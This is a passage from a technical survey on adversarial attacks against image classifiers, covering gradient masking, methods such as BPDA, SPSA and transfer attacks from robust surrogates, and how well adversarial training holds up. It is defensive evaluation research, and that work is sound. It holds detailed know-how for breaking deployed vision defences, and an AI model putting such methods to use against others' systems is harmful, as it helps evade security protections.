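A single pixel can illustrate the effect. Suppose the loss rises by one unit for every brightness level added to the pixel, except within one level of its original value, where the loss falls by one unit per level added. If the attacker can change the value by up to 16 levels, the best move is 16 levels up, which raises the loss by 14. A single-step attack follows the slope at the original value and moves the pixel 16 levels down, which lowers the loss by 14. If the attacker first jumps eight levels up or down at random, the loss at the new point rises with brightness, so the attacker uses the remaining eight levels to move up. The pixel ends either 16 levels up or back where it started, and the loss rises by 7 on average.

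Measurements on the real networks are consistent with this explanation. The single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a many-step attack could reach on the undefended Inception v3, and 7% on the trained network. The cosine between the single-step and many-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was longer in the trained network (0.17) than in the undefended one (0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat.

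The attack had also become weaker in general, not just against the network that trained on it. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the single-step examples crafted on the undefended Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those crafted on the trained version.

Training on the improved attack did not fix the problem by itself. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the attack with the random step. It classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack. In an update to their paper, they cite later work by Wong and colleagues, who made a similar single-step method work by tuning its step sizes and stopping training early. Tramèr and colleagues' own remedy, Ensemble Adversarial Training, takes some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot alter.

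### Gradient masking

The ImageNet network is a case of gradient masking, a defect in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Training produced the defect there, but designers can also build it in. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the built-in kind obfuscated gradients and divide it into three forms:

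- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation with no usable slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence alters the image or the network at random. The gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation, such as an optimisation loop that cleans the image before classification. The gradient shrinks or grows along the chain until it is useless.

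Thermometer encoding is an example of the first form. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. The code changes only in jumps, and its slope is zero between them. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA also works on many steps that clean the image, because a step that barely changes the image has roughly the same slope as no step at all. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation.

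They tried these methods on the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of them completely and the seventh partly, within the budgets set in the original papers. The table shows four of these defences.

| Defence | Form of masking | Data | Accuracy as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
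|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

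The attacks did not lower the accuracy claimed for the two defences without obfuscated gradients, which were the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues and a close variant. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%, because the model had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

The thermometer paper's own results were already a warning, because its white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, while examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered it to 67%.

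### Why a query attack can beat a gradient attack

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a name to the error in such tests. A model's obscurity to an attack is the gap between its measured and its true performance. In terms of accuracy:

$$\text{obscurity} = \text{accuracy under that attack} - \text{true robust accuracy}$$

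A stronger attack gives a lower bound on obscurity, the amount by which a weaker attack overstates robustness. In one version of PixelDefend, accuracy was 75% under a transferred single-step attack and 10% under a stronger query-based attack, so the first result overstated robustness by at least 65 percentage points.

The stronger attack was SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's scores. It randomly raises or lowers every pixel value by a small fixed amount and records the scores, then applies the opposite change to the original image and records them again. The difference gives the slope along that random direction, and averaging over many directions gives the gradient estimate.

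SPSA compares the loss at points some distance apart, so small irregularities between them need not affect its estimate of the slope. In the single-pixel example, the loss is 2 at four levels above the original value and −2 at four levels below, so SPSA would find an upward slope and move in the right direction. However, it needs many queries, and Uesato and colleagues describe such methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than attacks that use gradients.

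They also tried SPSA on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which they did not expect to mask its gradients. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. PGD is normally the stronger attack when a model's gradients are useful.

In 2020, researchers tested k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), a defence designed to mask its gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, k-WTA's designers reported 13.1% robust accuracy for a network with k-WTA alone and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training.

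In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations per step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second. The designers had also tested a black-box attack, but only one transferred from a separately trained copy of the network. Two such copies can differ greatly internally, so the transfer attack was too weak to expose the masking.

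k-WTA was one of thirteen defences from leading conferences in that study. Nearly all had already faced attacks described as adaptive, and the new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

### Nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, argue that robustness to white-box attacks does not always imply robustness to black-box attacks, because masked gradients can stop the former while the latter still work. This is true of gradient-based algorithms, but not of white-box attackers, who can choose another algorithm. The practical concern is still sound, because most designers had tested their defences thoroughly against white-box attacks and only lightly, if at all, against black-box ones.

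They therefore tested nine defences from 2018 or later on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Both attackers trained a surrogate and transferred examples from it. The "pure" attacker trained its surrogate on the original images and labels, without contacting the target. The adaptive attacker used labels from the defended model instead, much as Papernot and colleagues had done with MetaMind, and held between 1% and 100% of the original training images. Each attacker crafted examples with six methods, including FGSM and PGD, in targeted and untargeted versions.

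Mahmood and colleagues measured how many more adversarial examples each defence classified correctly than an undefended network did under the same attack. They left out adversarial training to isolate what each defence added.

Against the adaptive attacker with all the training data, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points on each dataset. Several did no better than the undefended network, or slightly worse, and k-WTA was among them. Only three defences passed 25 points on either dataset:

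- **Buffer Zones** takes a unanimous vote among networks that each see a differently transformed image, and rejects the input if they disagree. Its largest version gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 under one untargeted attack, but lost 17 points of clean accuracy.
- **The Odds are Odd** adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the class scores shift suspiciously. It gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the same attack, but averaged only 2.3 points on Fashion-MNIST across adaptive attackers with different amounts of data.
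- **Barrage of Random Transforms** applies a random series of changes to the image. It passed 25 points only on Fashion-MNIST, where one such version lost 15 points of clean accuracy.

The 25-point threshold is a matter of judgement, and a defence can add little when the attack already fails against the undefended network. The study also left out attacks that use only queries, on the grounds that a little randomness can defeat them.

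None of this is evidence of a model that truly resists white-box attackers and falls to black-box ones. Four of the nine defences, including k-WTA and The Odds are Odd, were among the thirteen that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had broken with white-box access. The Odds are Odd gave some protection against black-box attackers but none against an adaptive white-box attack, which is the order that containment predicts. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255, but the adaptive attack fooled the classifier every time and the defence detected none of the examples.

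### How to recognise masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a white-box test has failed to find the adversarial examples that exist. Each is a result that a competent attack should make impossible, or nearly so:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack.
- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one, which suggests that the many-step attack has got stuck.
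- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, even though it permits every image that the smaller budget did.
- The attack falls short of 100% success with no budget at all, when it could simply replace the image with one from another class.

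A claim of robustness can be impossible even when the size of the attacker's changes is limited. Carlini and colleagues point out that changing each pixel by up to half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that limit.

They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide masking. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 50 of 100 images and a black-box attack breaks 40. These averages look normal because the white-box attack breaks more images. But if 15 of the 40 images survived the white-box attack, then 65 images have a known adversarial example. Robust accuracy against an attacker with the model is therefore at most 35%, at least 15 points below the 50% that the white-box attack suggested. Any adversarial example found without access to the model also counts against its white-box robustness, so a black-box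 attack that succeeds where a white-box attack failed does not reveal a second kind of robustness.

If a black-box attack narrowly beats a white-box attack, the white-box attack may only have needed more effort. *Square Attack* (2019) compared its black-box attack with PGD, a white-box attack, on standard adversarially trained models. The black-box attack was competitive even when PGD restarted 100 times per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 times on MNIST.

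Masking still turns up in new work, sometimes by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained networks on images for counting votes and found that some gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Because computer arithmetic has limited precision, the loss gradient then came out as zero, and the networks looked robust. A modified loss function made the attack work again.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and rebuild an image to remove an attacker's changes. One, called Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks. White-box PGD was the best attack, or close to it, on another defence called CRDR. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, however, gradients from a substitute network sometimes worked better, so CRDR may mask its gradients somewhat at large budgets.

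A model can pass these checks without being robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defences could probably satisfy all of their checklist. Black-box attacks also have weaknesses. Randomised models often defeat query-based attacks, and transfer attacks need a surrogate similar to the target. Tramèr and colleagues estimated in 2020 that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

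Recent papers sometimes treat the weakness of a black-box attack as evidence that a defence does not mask gradients, although the attack may be weak for other reasons. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites Square Attack doing less damage than AutoAttack's other three attacks as a sign that its defence does not mask gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), a study of classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples, SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type of model. The researchers took this as confirmation that the other types did not mask gradients. But they estimated most gradients from only 16 random samples, while the attack that broke k-WTA used 20,000, so SPSA may have been weaker than PGD only because it used too few samples.

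## Does adversarial training also protect against black-box attacks?

Adversarial training prepares a model for a white-box attacker, because PGD crafts the training examples from the model's own gradients. A black-box attacker searches the same permitted images with less information, so the training should also help against black-box attacks, and tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 show that it does. But most published tests overstate the benefit, because their attackers crafted examples on undefended models, which are poor surrogates for a robust target.

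### Why the protection should carry over

Suppose a black-box attack turns an image $x$ into $x_a$, by whatever method. If the attacker keeps to the budget, $x_a$ belongs to the set $S(x)$ of permitted images, and therefore

$$L(f_\theta(x_a), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

Adversarial training lowers the average of the right-hand side over the training images. If it succeeds, the loss is low across the whole permitted set, so it doesn't matter how an attacker chooses from that set.

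If the attack used in training is too weak, the model can end up with masked gradients rather than robustness, as the single-step ImageNet network did. Adversarial training also lowers the loss only on images like those in the training set, and only for changes within the perturbation budget used in training.

The inequality doesn't show how much worse off the black-box attacker is, but the linear toy model gives a rough estimate. In that model, a white-box attacker needs a budget of $m$, the distance to the decision boundary, and a transfer attacker needs $m/c$, where $c$ is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Adversarial training moves the boundary further away, which raises both budgets. If it also makes the target's gradient less aligned with those of undefended networks, $c$ falls for undefended surrogates and the transfer attacker's budget rises further. For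 example, if training makes $m$ five times as large and halves $c$, the white-box attacker needs five times the old budget and the transfer attacker needs ten times. However, the transfer attacker can remove the extra factor of two by finding a surrogate whose gradients match the target's better.

### Fourteen black-box attacks on robust ImageNet models

Djilani and colleagues tested robust ImageNet models with 5,000 validation images and a budget of 4/255. They ran ten transfer attacks, all untargeted. These included MI-FGSM, Ghost Networks, which randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, and LGV, which trains the surrogate a little further at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting versions together. They also ran four attacks that use the target's replies:

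- **Square Attack** had up to 1,000 queries per image.
- **SignFlip** reads only the top label, also with up to 1,000 queries.
- **BASES** had ten surrogates to reweight.
- **TREMBA** first trains a network on four surrogates to generate perturbations, then uses the replies to search among the perturbations it can produce.

All the surrogates were undefended. The first comparison was between an undefended ResNet-50 and one with ordinary adversarial training. On the undefended network, MI-FGSM succeeded on 57.8% of inputs, BASES on 81.1%, TREMBA on 89.6% and LGV on 90.1%. On the adversarially trained network, every transfer attack stayed below 3%, BASES reached 2.8% and TREMBA 3.6%. Square Attack was the most successful black-box attack, at 16.1%. White-box AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8%, and because the network also misclassifies many clean images, its robust accuracy is only 34.96%.

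In their summary, Djilani and colleagues describe a fall in Square Attack's success rate from 79% on the undefended network to 16%, but elsewhere they give the 79% as a result at 16/255 with twice as many queries. At 4/255, they report only that the attack succeeded on more than 40% of inputs on the undefended network. Some of their other comparisons also use 16/255, which raises the undefended baselines. For example, MI-FGSM at that budget succeeded on 88.8% of inputs on the undefended network and 10.5% on the robust one.

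Giving the attacks more steps helped very little. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the number of steps that BASES takes on its surrogates and the number of search steps in TREMBA, TREMBA's success rate rose from 3.6% to 5.2%, while that of BASES fell from 2.8% to 2.6%. We would expect this if the surrogates were the problem, since more steps only fit the attack more closely to networks that differ from the target. Square Attack probably leads because it uses no surrogate, and it would presumably get closer to AutoAttack with more than 1,000 queries.

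A larger perturbation budget helped the attacks more, but they still failed on most inputs. At 16/255, four times the budget in the main test, TREMBA succeeded on 32.7% of inputs on the robust ResNet-50. With twice as many queries, it reached 37.8%. The other transfer attacks and BASES stayed below 20%.

### Where the white-box and black-box rankings differ

Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The three ResNets had ordinary adversarial training. The two ConvNeXts and two Swins come from one team, which also used pretraining, heavy data augmentation and averaging of the network's weights during training. The table lists the models from lowest-ranked to highest, with success rates at 4/255 using undefended surrogates. A dash means the published tables give no figure.

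| Model | AutoAttack (white-box) | Best transfer attack | BASES | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 34.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
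| ConvNeXt V2-L and Swin-L mixture | 25.5% | 2.7% | 4.8% | – |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.7% |

On every model, the white-box attack succeeded far more often than any black-box attack. The models also ranked in roughly the same order under both kinds of attack. From ResNet-18 to Swin-L, the success rate fell by about half for AutoAttack (white-box) and by more than half for Square Attack (black-box).

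Among the four ConvNeXt and Swin models, however, black-box success levels off. The larger versions have more than twice as many parameters as the smaller ones, and AutoAttack does one or two points worse on them, but black-box success does not change consistently. Djilani and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. It may also be a limit of the test, because the black-box attacks are so weak that they could hardly reveal a one- or two-point difference in robustness. One percent of 5,000 images is only 50, and MI-FGSM's results on the four models differ by at most 13 images.

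The mixture, which is the ImageNet version of MixedNUTS, is a clearer exception. It combines an undefended ConvNeXt V2 with an adversarially trained Swin-L. RobustBench ranks it second among the nine, with a robust accuracy of 58.50%, against 59.56% for Swin-L alone. Yet BASES succeeded on the mixture almost four times as often as on Swin-L. The mixture even did worse than the robust ResNet-50 against seven of the twelve attacks that used surrogates, although the ResNet-50's robust accuracy is more than 23 points lower. MI-FGSM, for example, succeeded on 2.0% of inputs for the mixture and 1.7% for the ResNet-50.

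Djilani and colleagues suggest that the mixture is more vulnerable to attacks crafted on undefended surrogates because its undefended half resembles them. Their later results support this. When they used robust surrogates instead, eight of the eleven attacks succeeded slightly less often on the mixture than on Swin-L. Which model looks safer therefore depends on the surrogate. An attacker who can choose will use the most successful attack, which for both models was BASES with robust surrogates. It succeeded on 11.8% of inputs on the mixture and 12.6% on Swin-L, so the mixture's weakness against undefended surrogates matters little against such an attacker.

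### Attacks from robust surrogates

For these later tests, Djilani and colleagues replaced an undefended WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. For BASES and TREMBA, which need several surrogates, they also added the robust Swin-B. The table compares success rates for two of the attacks at 4/255.

| Target | BASES, undefended surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates | Ghost Networks, undefended surrogate | Ghost Networks, robust surrogate |
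|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 2.36% | 11.95% | 1.13% | 14.15% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 1.16% | 12.02% | 0.48% | 9.23% |
| Robust Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% | 0.53% | 8.16% |

Switching to robust surrogates made BASES ten times as successful against Swin-L, and Ghost Networks fifteen times as successful. Averaged over all attacks, the switch raised the success rate by more than six percentage points against robust targets and lowered it by about 35 points against the undefended one.

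BASES may have done as well on Swin-L as on the much less robust ResNet-18 partly because Swin-L shares its design and training recipe with Swin-B, a smaller version. If a company deployed Swin-L, a closely related model would already be public. Ghost Networks' only surrogate was a convolutional network trained with a different recipe. Swin-L is a transformer, so the Ghost Networks gain must come mostly from the surrogate's robustness.

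Gradient measurements are consistent with this. Djilani and colleagues computed the cosine between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of undefended ones, even across very different architectures and sizes. In the toy model, better alignment corresponds to a larger $c$, which lowers the budget the attacker needs.

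LGV gained almost nothing from a robust surrogate, going from 1.1% to 1.6% on Swin-L. Before attacking, LGV trains the surrogate further on ordinary images, and Djilani and colleagues found that this removed all of the surrogate's robustness. Ten versions of the surrogate produced by LGV had a robust accuracy of 0%, compared with an average of 51.5% for ten produced by Ghost Networks.

Black-box attacks still succeeded less often than white-box ones. On Swin-L, the white-box AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0% of inputs, about twice as many as the best black-box attack. But its success rate was 20 times that of BASES with undefended surrogates, so a defender who relied on a test with those surrogates would have greatly underestimated the risk.

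### The same effect across 181 models

Djilani and colleagues attacked five targets with robust surrogates. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested the effect on 163 targets, using nine transfer attacks and 18 other models as surrogates. The defended models came from RobustBench, and the perturbation budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They ranked the defended models by robust accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and used the worst, median and best on each dataset as surrogates.

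The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rates, averaged over all nine attacks.

| Targets | Undefended surrogates | Median defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attackers did better on both datasets when the surrogate matched the target. The averages include some attacks that barely work on any defended model, but a real attacker would choose a better one. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack added 4.6 points with undefended surrogates and 17.2 points with the median defended surrogate. On ImageNet, the figures were 3.7 and 8.1 points. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks severely underestimated transfer attacks on defended models because they used only undefended surrogates.

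Adversarial training still protects well against transfer attacks. The best transfer attack on undefended CIFAR-10 models raised error by 92 points, more than five times the increase from the best one on defended models. For comparison, white-box AutoAttack raises error by 20 points even on the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench.

### Should a defender hide that a model is defended?

If attackers do better with a matching surrogate, a defender might gain by concealing whether the model is defended at all. Fenaux and colleagues analysed this as a game in which the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and the defender chooses a defended or undefended model to deploy. The attacker wants the error rate as high as possible and the defender wants it as low as possible. For one attack on ImageNet, VNI-FGSM, the error rates were:

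| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Defended surrogate** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender discloses whether the deployed model is defended, the attacker picks the matching surrogate. The error rate is then 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one, so the defender should deploy the defended one.

With secrecy, the defender can do slightly better by switching between the two at random. Let $p$ be the share of the time that the undefended model is in use. The defender chooses $p$ so that both surrogates cause the same number of errors:

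$$58.16\,p + 30.01\,(1-p) = 34.84\,p + 36.41\,(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, secrecy does not lower the error rate against the same attack, because the defended model has the lower error rate whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, the defender lost nothing from disclosure on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can conflict with security. It does in their game, but the loss is tiny compared with the benefit of defending the model at all, which is almost 22 points in the VNI-FGSM example.

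The small gain in that example comes from the undefended model's higher accuracy on clean images, not from confusing the attacker into a weaker attack on it. With the defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM added 10.6 points of error to undefended targets and 8.1 to defended ones. The undefended targets still had fewer errors overall because their error on clean images was 24.2%, compared with 28.3% for the defended ones. The defender is trading robustness for clean accuracy some of the time.

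The game also assumes that the attacker cannot query the target. A few test inputs might reveal which model is in use, and anyone who obtained the undefended model could break it with a white-box attack. The defender needs to hide only which model is running at a given moment. Keeping the policy secret does not help, because the calculation of $p$ already assumes that the attacker knows the proportions.

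### How robust should the surrogate be?

The results so far suggest that attackers should use a robust surrogate against a robust target and an undefended surrogate against an undefended one. The first half of this rule looks sound, and the surrogate's exact degree of robustness may not matter much. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, and used each as the surrogate against the others. For all nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robust accuracy and the attack's success lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and they conclude that the two are unrelated. With only ten surrogates, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate relation.

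The second half of the rule depends on the budget. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) attacked an undefended Swin-B at 16/255, using as surrogates versions of one ResNet-50 that differed only in the perturbation budget of their adversarial training. MI-FGSM succeeded 41.2% of the time with the undefended surrogate and 88.4% with the one trained at 0.5/255. The rate then fell steadily as the training budget grew, reaching 44.4% at 8/255, but every robust surrogate did better than the undefended one.

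Djilani and colleagues had found the opposite at 4/255, where undefended surrogates were far better against an undefended ResNet-50. The difference in budget is a more likely explanation than the similar architectures of their undefended surrogate and that target. Fenaux and colleagues also used 4/255 on ImageNet, and undefended surrogates were better on average across 68 undefended targets of many kinds. Robust networks respond mainly to large, visible features, so an attack crafted on one may need a perturbation larger than 4/255 to fool other networks. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

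### A common attack setting that backfires

Robust surrogates also change which attack settings work best. Many transfer attacks use input diversity (DI), which randomly shrinks and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the attack relies less on the surrogate's peculiarities. Jiang and Chen found that DI helps when the surrogate is undefended and usually hurts when it is robust. On ImageNet at 16/255, averaged over four undefended targets, DI raised the success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with an undefended ResNet-50 surrogate but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with a robust one. Resizing did about four times as much harm as the shifting that comes with padding.

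Their explanation is that DI averages away noise in the gradient but also distorts it. They measured the noise by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradients at slightly altered copies. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 for the undefended ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the robust one. The robust network's gradient had almost no noise to remove, so DI only distorted it. This explanation doesn't fit the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255, whose gradients are about as noisy as those of undefended networks. DI should therefore help it, but results were 6.6 points worse with DI.

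Jiang and Chen warn that an evaluator who crafts attacks on a robust surrogate and leaves DI on will overestimate the target's robustness. Their evidence is strong for undefended targets, but the harm from DI mostly disappears for robust targets, which a defender would usually want to test. With one robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, DI lowered attack success by 6.8 points on an undefended target and raised it by 0.1 points on a robust one.

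Djilani and colleagues' results show the effect of DI separately, because they ran the same basic attack with it (DI-FGSM) and without it (MI-FGSM). With a robust surrogate, DI changed the success rate on four robust targets by between −0.5 and +1.4 points. Someone evaluating a robust model therefore has much more to gain from replacing an undefended surrogate with a robust one than from turning DI off.

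### Changes and images that training did not cover

All of these tests capped the change to each pixel value, as the defended models' training had done, but a black-box attacker can alter an image in other ways. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against the usual per-pixel cap of 8/255. It kept 46.71% accuracy under white-box attacks with that cap, but only 4.88% under attacks with an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of all the changes and so permits very large changes to a few pixels. The accuracy of a version trained with a different optimiser fell from 44.11% to 7.95%.

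These were white-box attacks, so they give only a lower limit on accuracy under a black-box attack. But the inequality at the start of this section gives no guarantee of robustness here, because the altered images lie outside the set the model trained on. Training against both kinds of change raised accuracy under the $\ell_1$ attacks to 45.73%. It also lowered accuracy under the per-pixel cap to 38.87% and accuracy on clean images from 83.16% to 73.27%.

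The test images may also differ from those used in training. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, studied five networks that detect faked faces. They trained the detectors on videos from FaceForensics++ and tested them on both that collection and Celeb-DF-V2, which uses a different face-swapping method. They crafted all the attacks, including those they label white-box, on the original, undefended detectors, with a budget of 9/255.

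Serrano and colleagues used a weaker form of adversarial training than the usual one. They prepared the adversarial examples in advance on undefended detectors and made them a fifth of the training set, so the attack did not adapt as the model improved. This still worked well on FaceForensics++. Examples crafted on one undefended detector fooled a different undefended detector 68.7% of the time. Training on PGD examples from all five detectors reduced the rate to 14.4%, and training on examples from three attacks and all five detectors reduced it to 6.2%. The last figure overstates the protection, because the test used the same three attacks and surrogates as the training. When they left one attack out of training and used only examples from each detector's own architecture, that attack still succeeded 39% to 40% of the time.

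On Celeb-DF-V2, adversarial training barely lowered the attacks' success rate and sometimes raised it. The rate was 55.8% against the undefended detectors, 54.1% after training on PGD examples from all five detectors, 57.0% after training on all three attacks, and 66.0% after training on single-step FGSM examples from each detector's own architecture. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned to recognise the particular traces that the attacks leave on FaceForensics++ images.

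The attacks did not cause all of those failures. The success rate counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong, and the detectors were already much worse at telling real from fake on clean Celeb-DF-V2 images.

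## Can a model resist transfer attacks without resisting white-box attacks?

Adversarial training is meant to keep the loss low on every image within the perturbation budget, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. A transfer attacker submits only a tiny fraction of the images in that budget, the ones that fool some other model. A defender who expects only transfer attacks could train on those images alone. In *PubDef*, Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. Its accuracy was 88.6% under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks and 0% under white-box PGD.

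So a model can resist transfer attacks without resisting white-box ones, though it is less certain how long this protection lasts. An earlier method, Ensemble Adversarial Training, also resisted the transfer attacks of its day, but its accuracy fell sharply once attackers learned to use their surrogates better.

### Ensemble Adversarial Training

Tramèr and colleagues designed Ensemble Adversarial Training to avoid the masked gradients that single-step training had produced. Despite the name, it yields a single network. The ensemble only supplies training attacks and takes no part in the predictions. The procedure is:

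1. Take one or more ordinary pretrained networks and keep their parameters fixed.
2. For each batch of training images, pick a source at random, either one of the fixed networks or the network in training.
3. Replace half the images in the batch with single-step adversarial examples crafted on that source.
4. Update the network in training, and leave the others alone.

The network being trained can't weaken the fixed networks' attacks, so it has to classify the attacked images correctly. The method also takes little compute, because it can calculate the fixed networks' gradients once for the whole training set.

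Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/256. They ran five attack algorithms on each of three networks not used in training, and on all three together, for a total of 20 transfer attacks. The table shows error rates, with the most damaging of the 20 attacks in the last column.

| Network and training | Clean images | White-box, single step | Worst transfer attack |
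|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
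| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble training with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

On Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble training lowered the worst transferred error from 34.5% to 27.0% and raised the clean error by only 0.4 points. On Inception v3, adding a third fixed network lowered the transferred error by 0.6 points but raised the white-box single-step error by 13 points, because Inception v3 trained on its own adversarial examples less often. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly because the attacks used in training come from outside the network being trained, and that a greater variety of sources adds little.

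White-box attacks with more than a single plain step still worked, with error rates similar to those of the Inception v3 with single-step training. But the gradients had become more useful to an attacker. On the ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the loss that a many-step attack could reach, compared with 7% after single-step training.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a network trained in this way has bounded error against a future black-box attacker, provided the attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the attacks used in training, but attackers soon broke that condition.

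### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the attacks could not query the defences. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 unpublished images, with perturbation budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

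Tramèr and colleagues' Inception-ResNet-v2 placed first of 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3% against the runner-up's 89.9%. They then published the network, and the organisers used it as a baseline in the final round, where it came 56th.

| Defence in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser in front of four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
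| Random resizing and padding in front of the published network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random perturbation in front of the published network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The published network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

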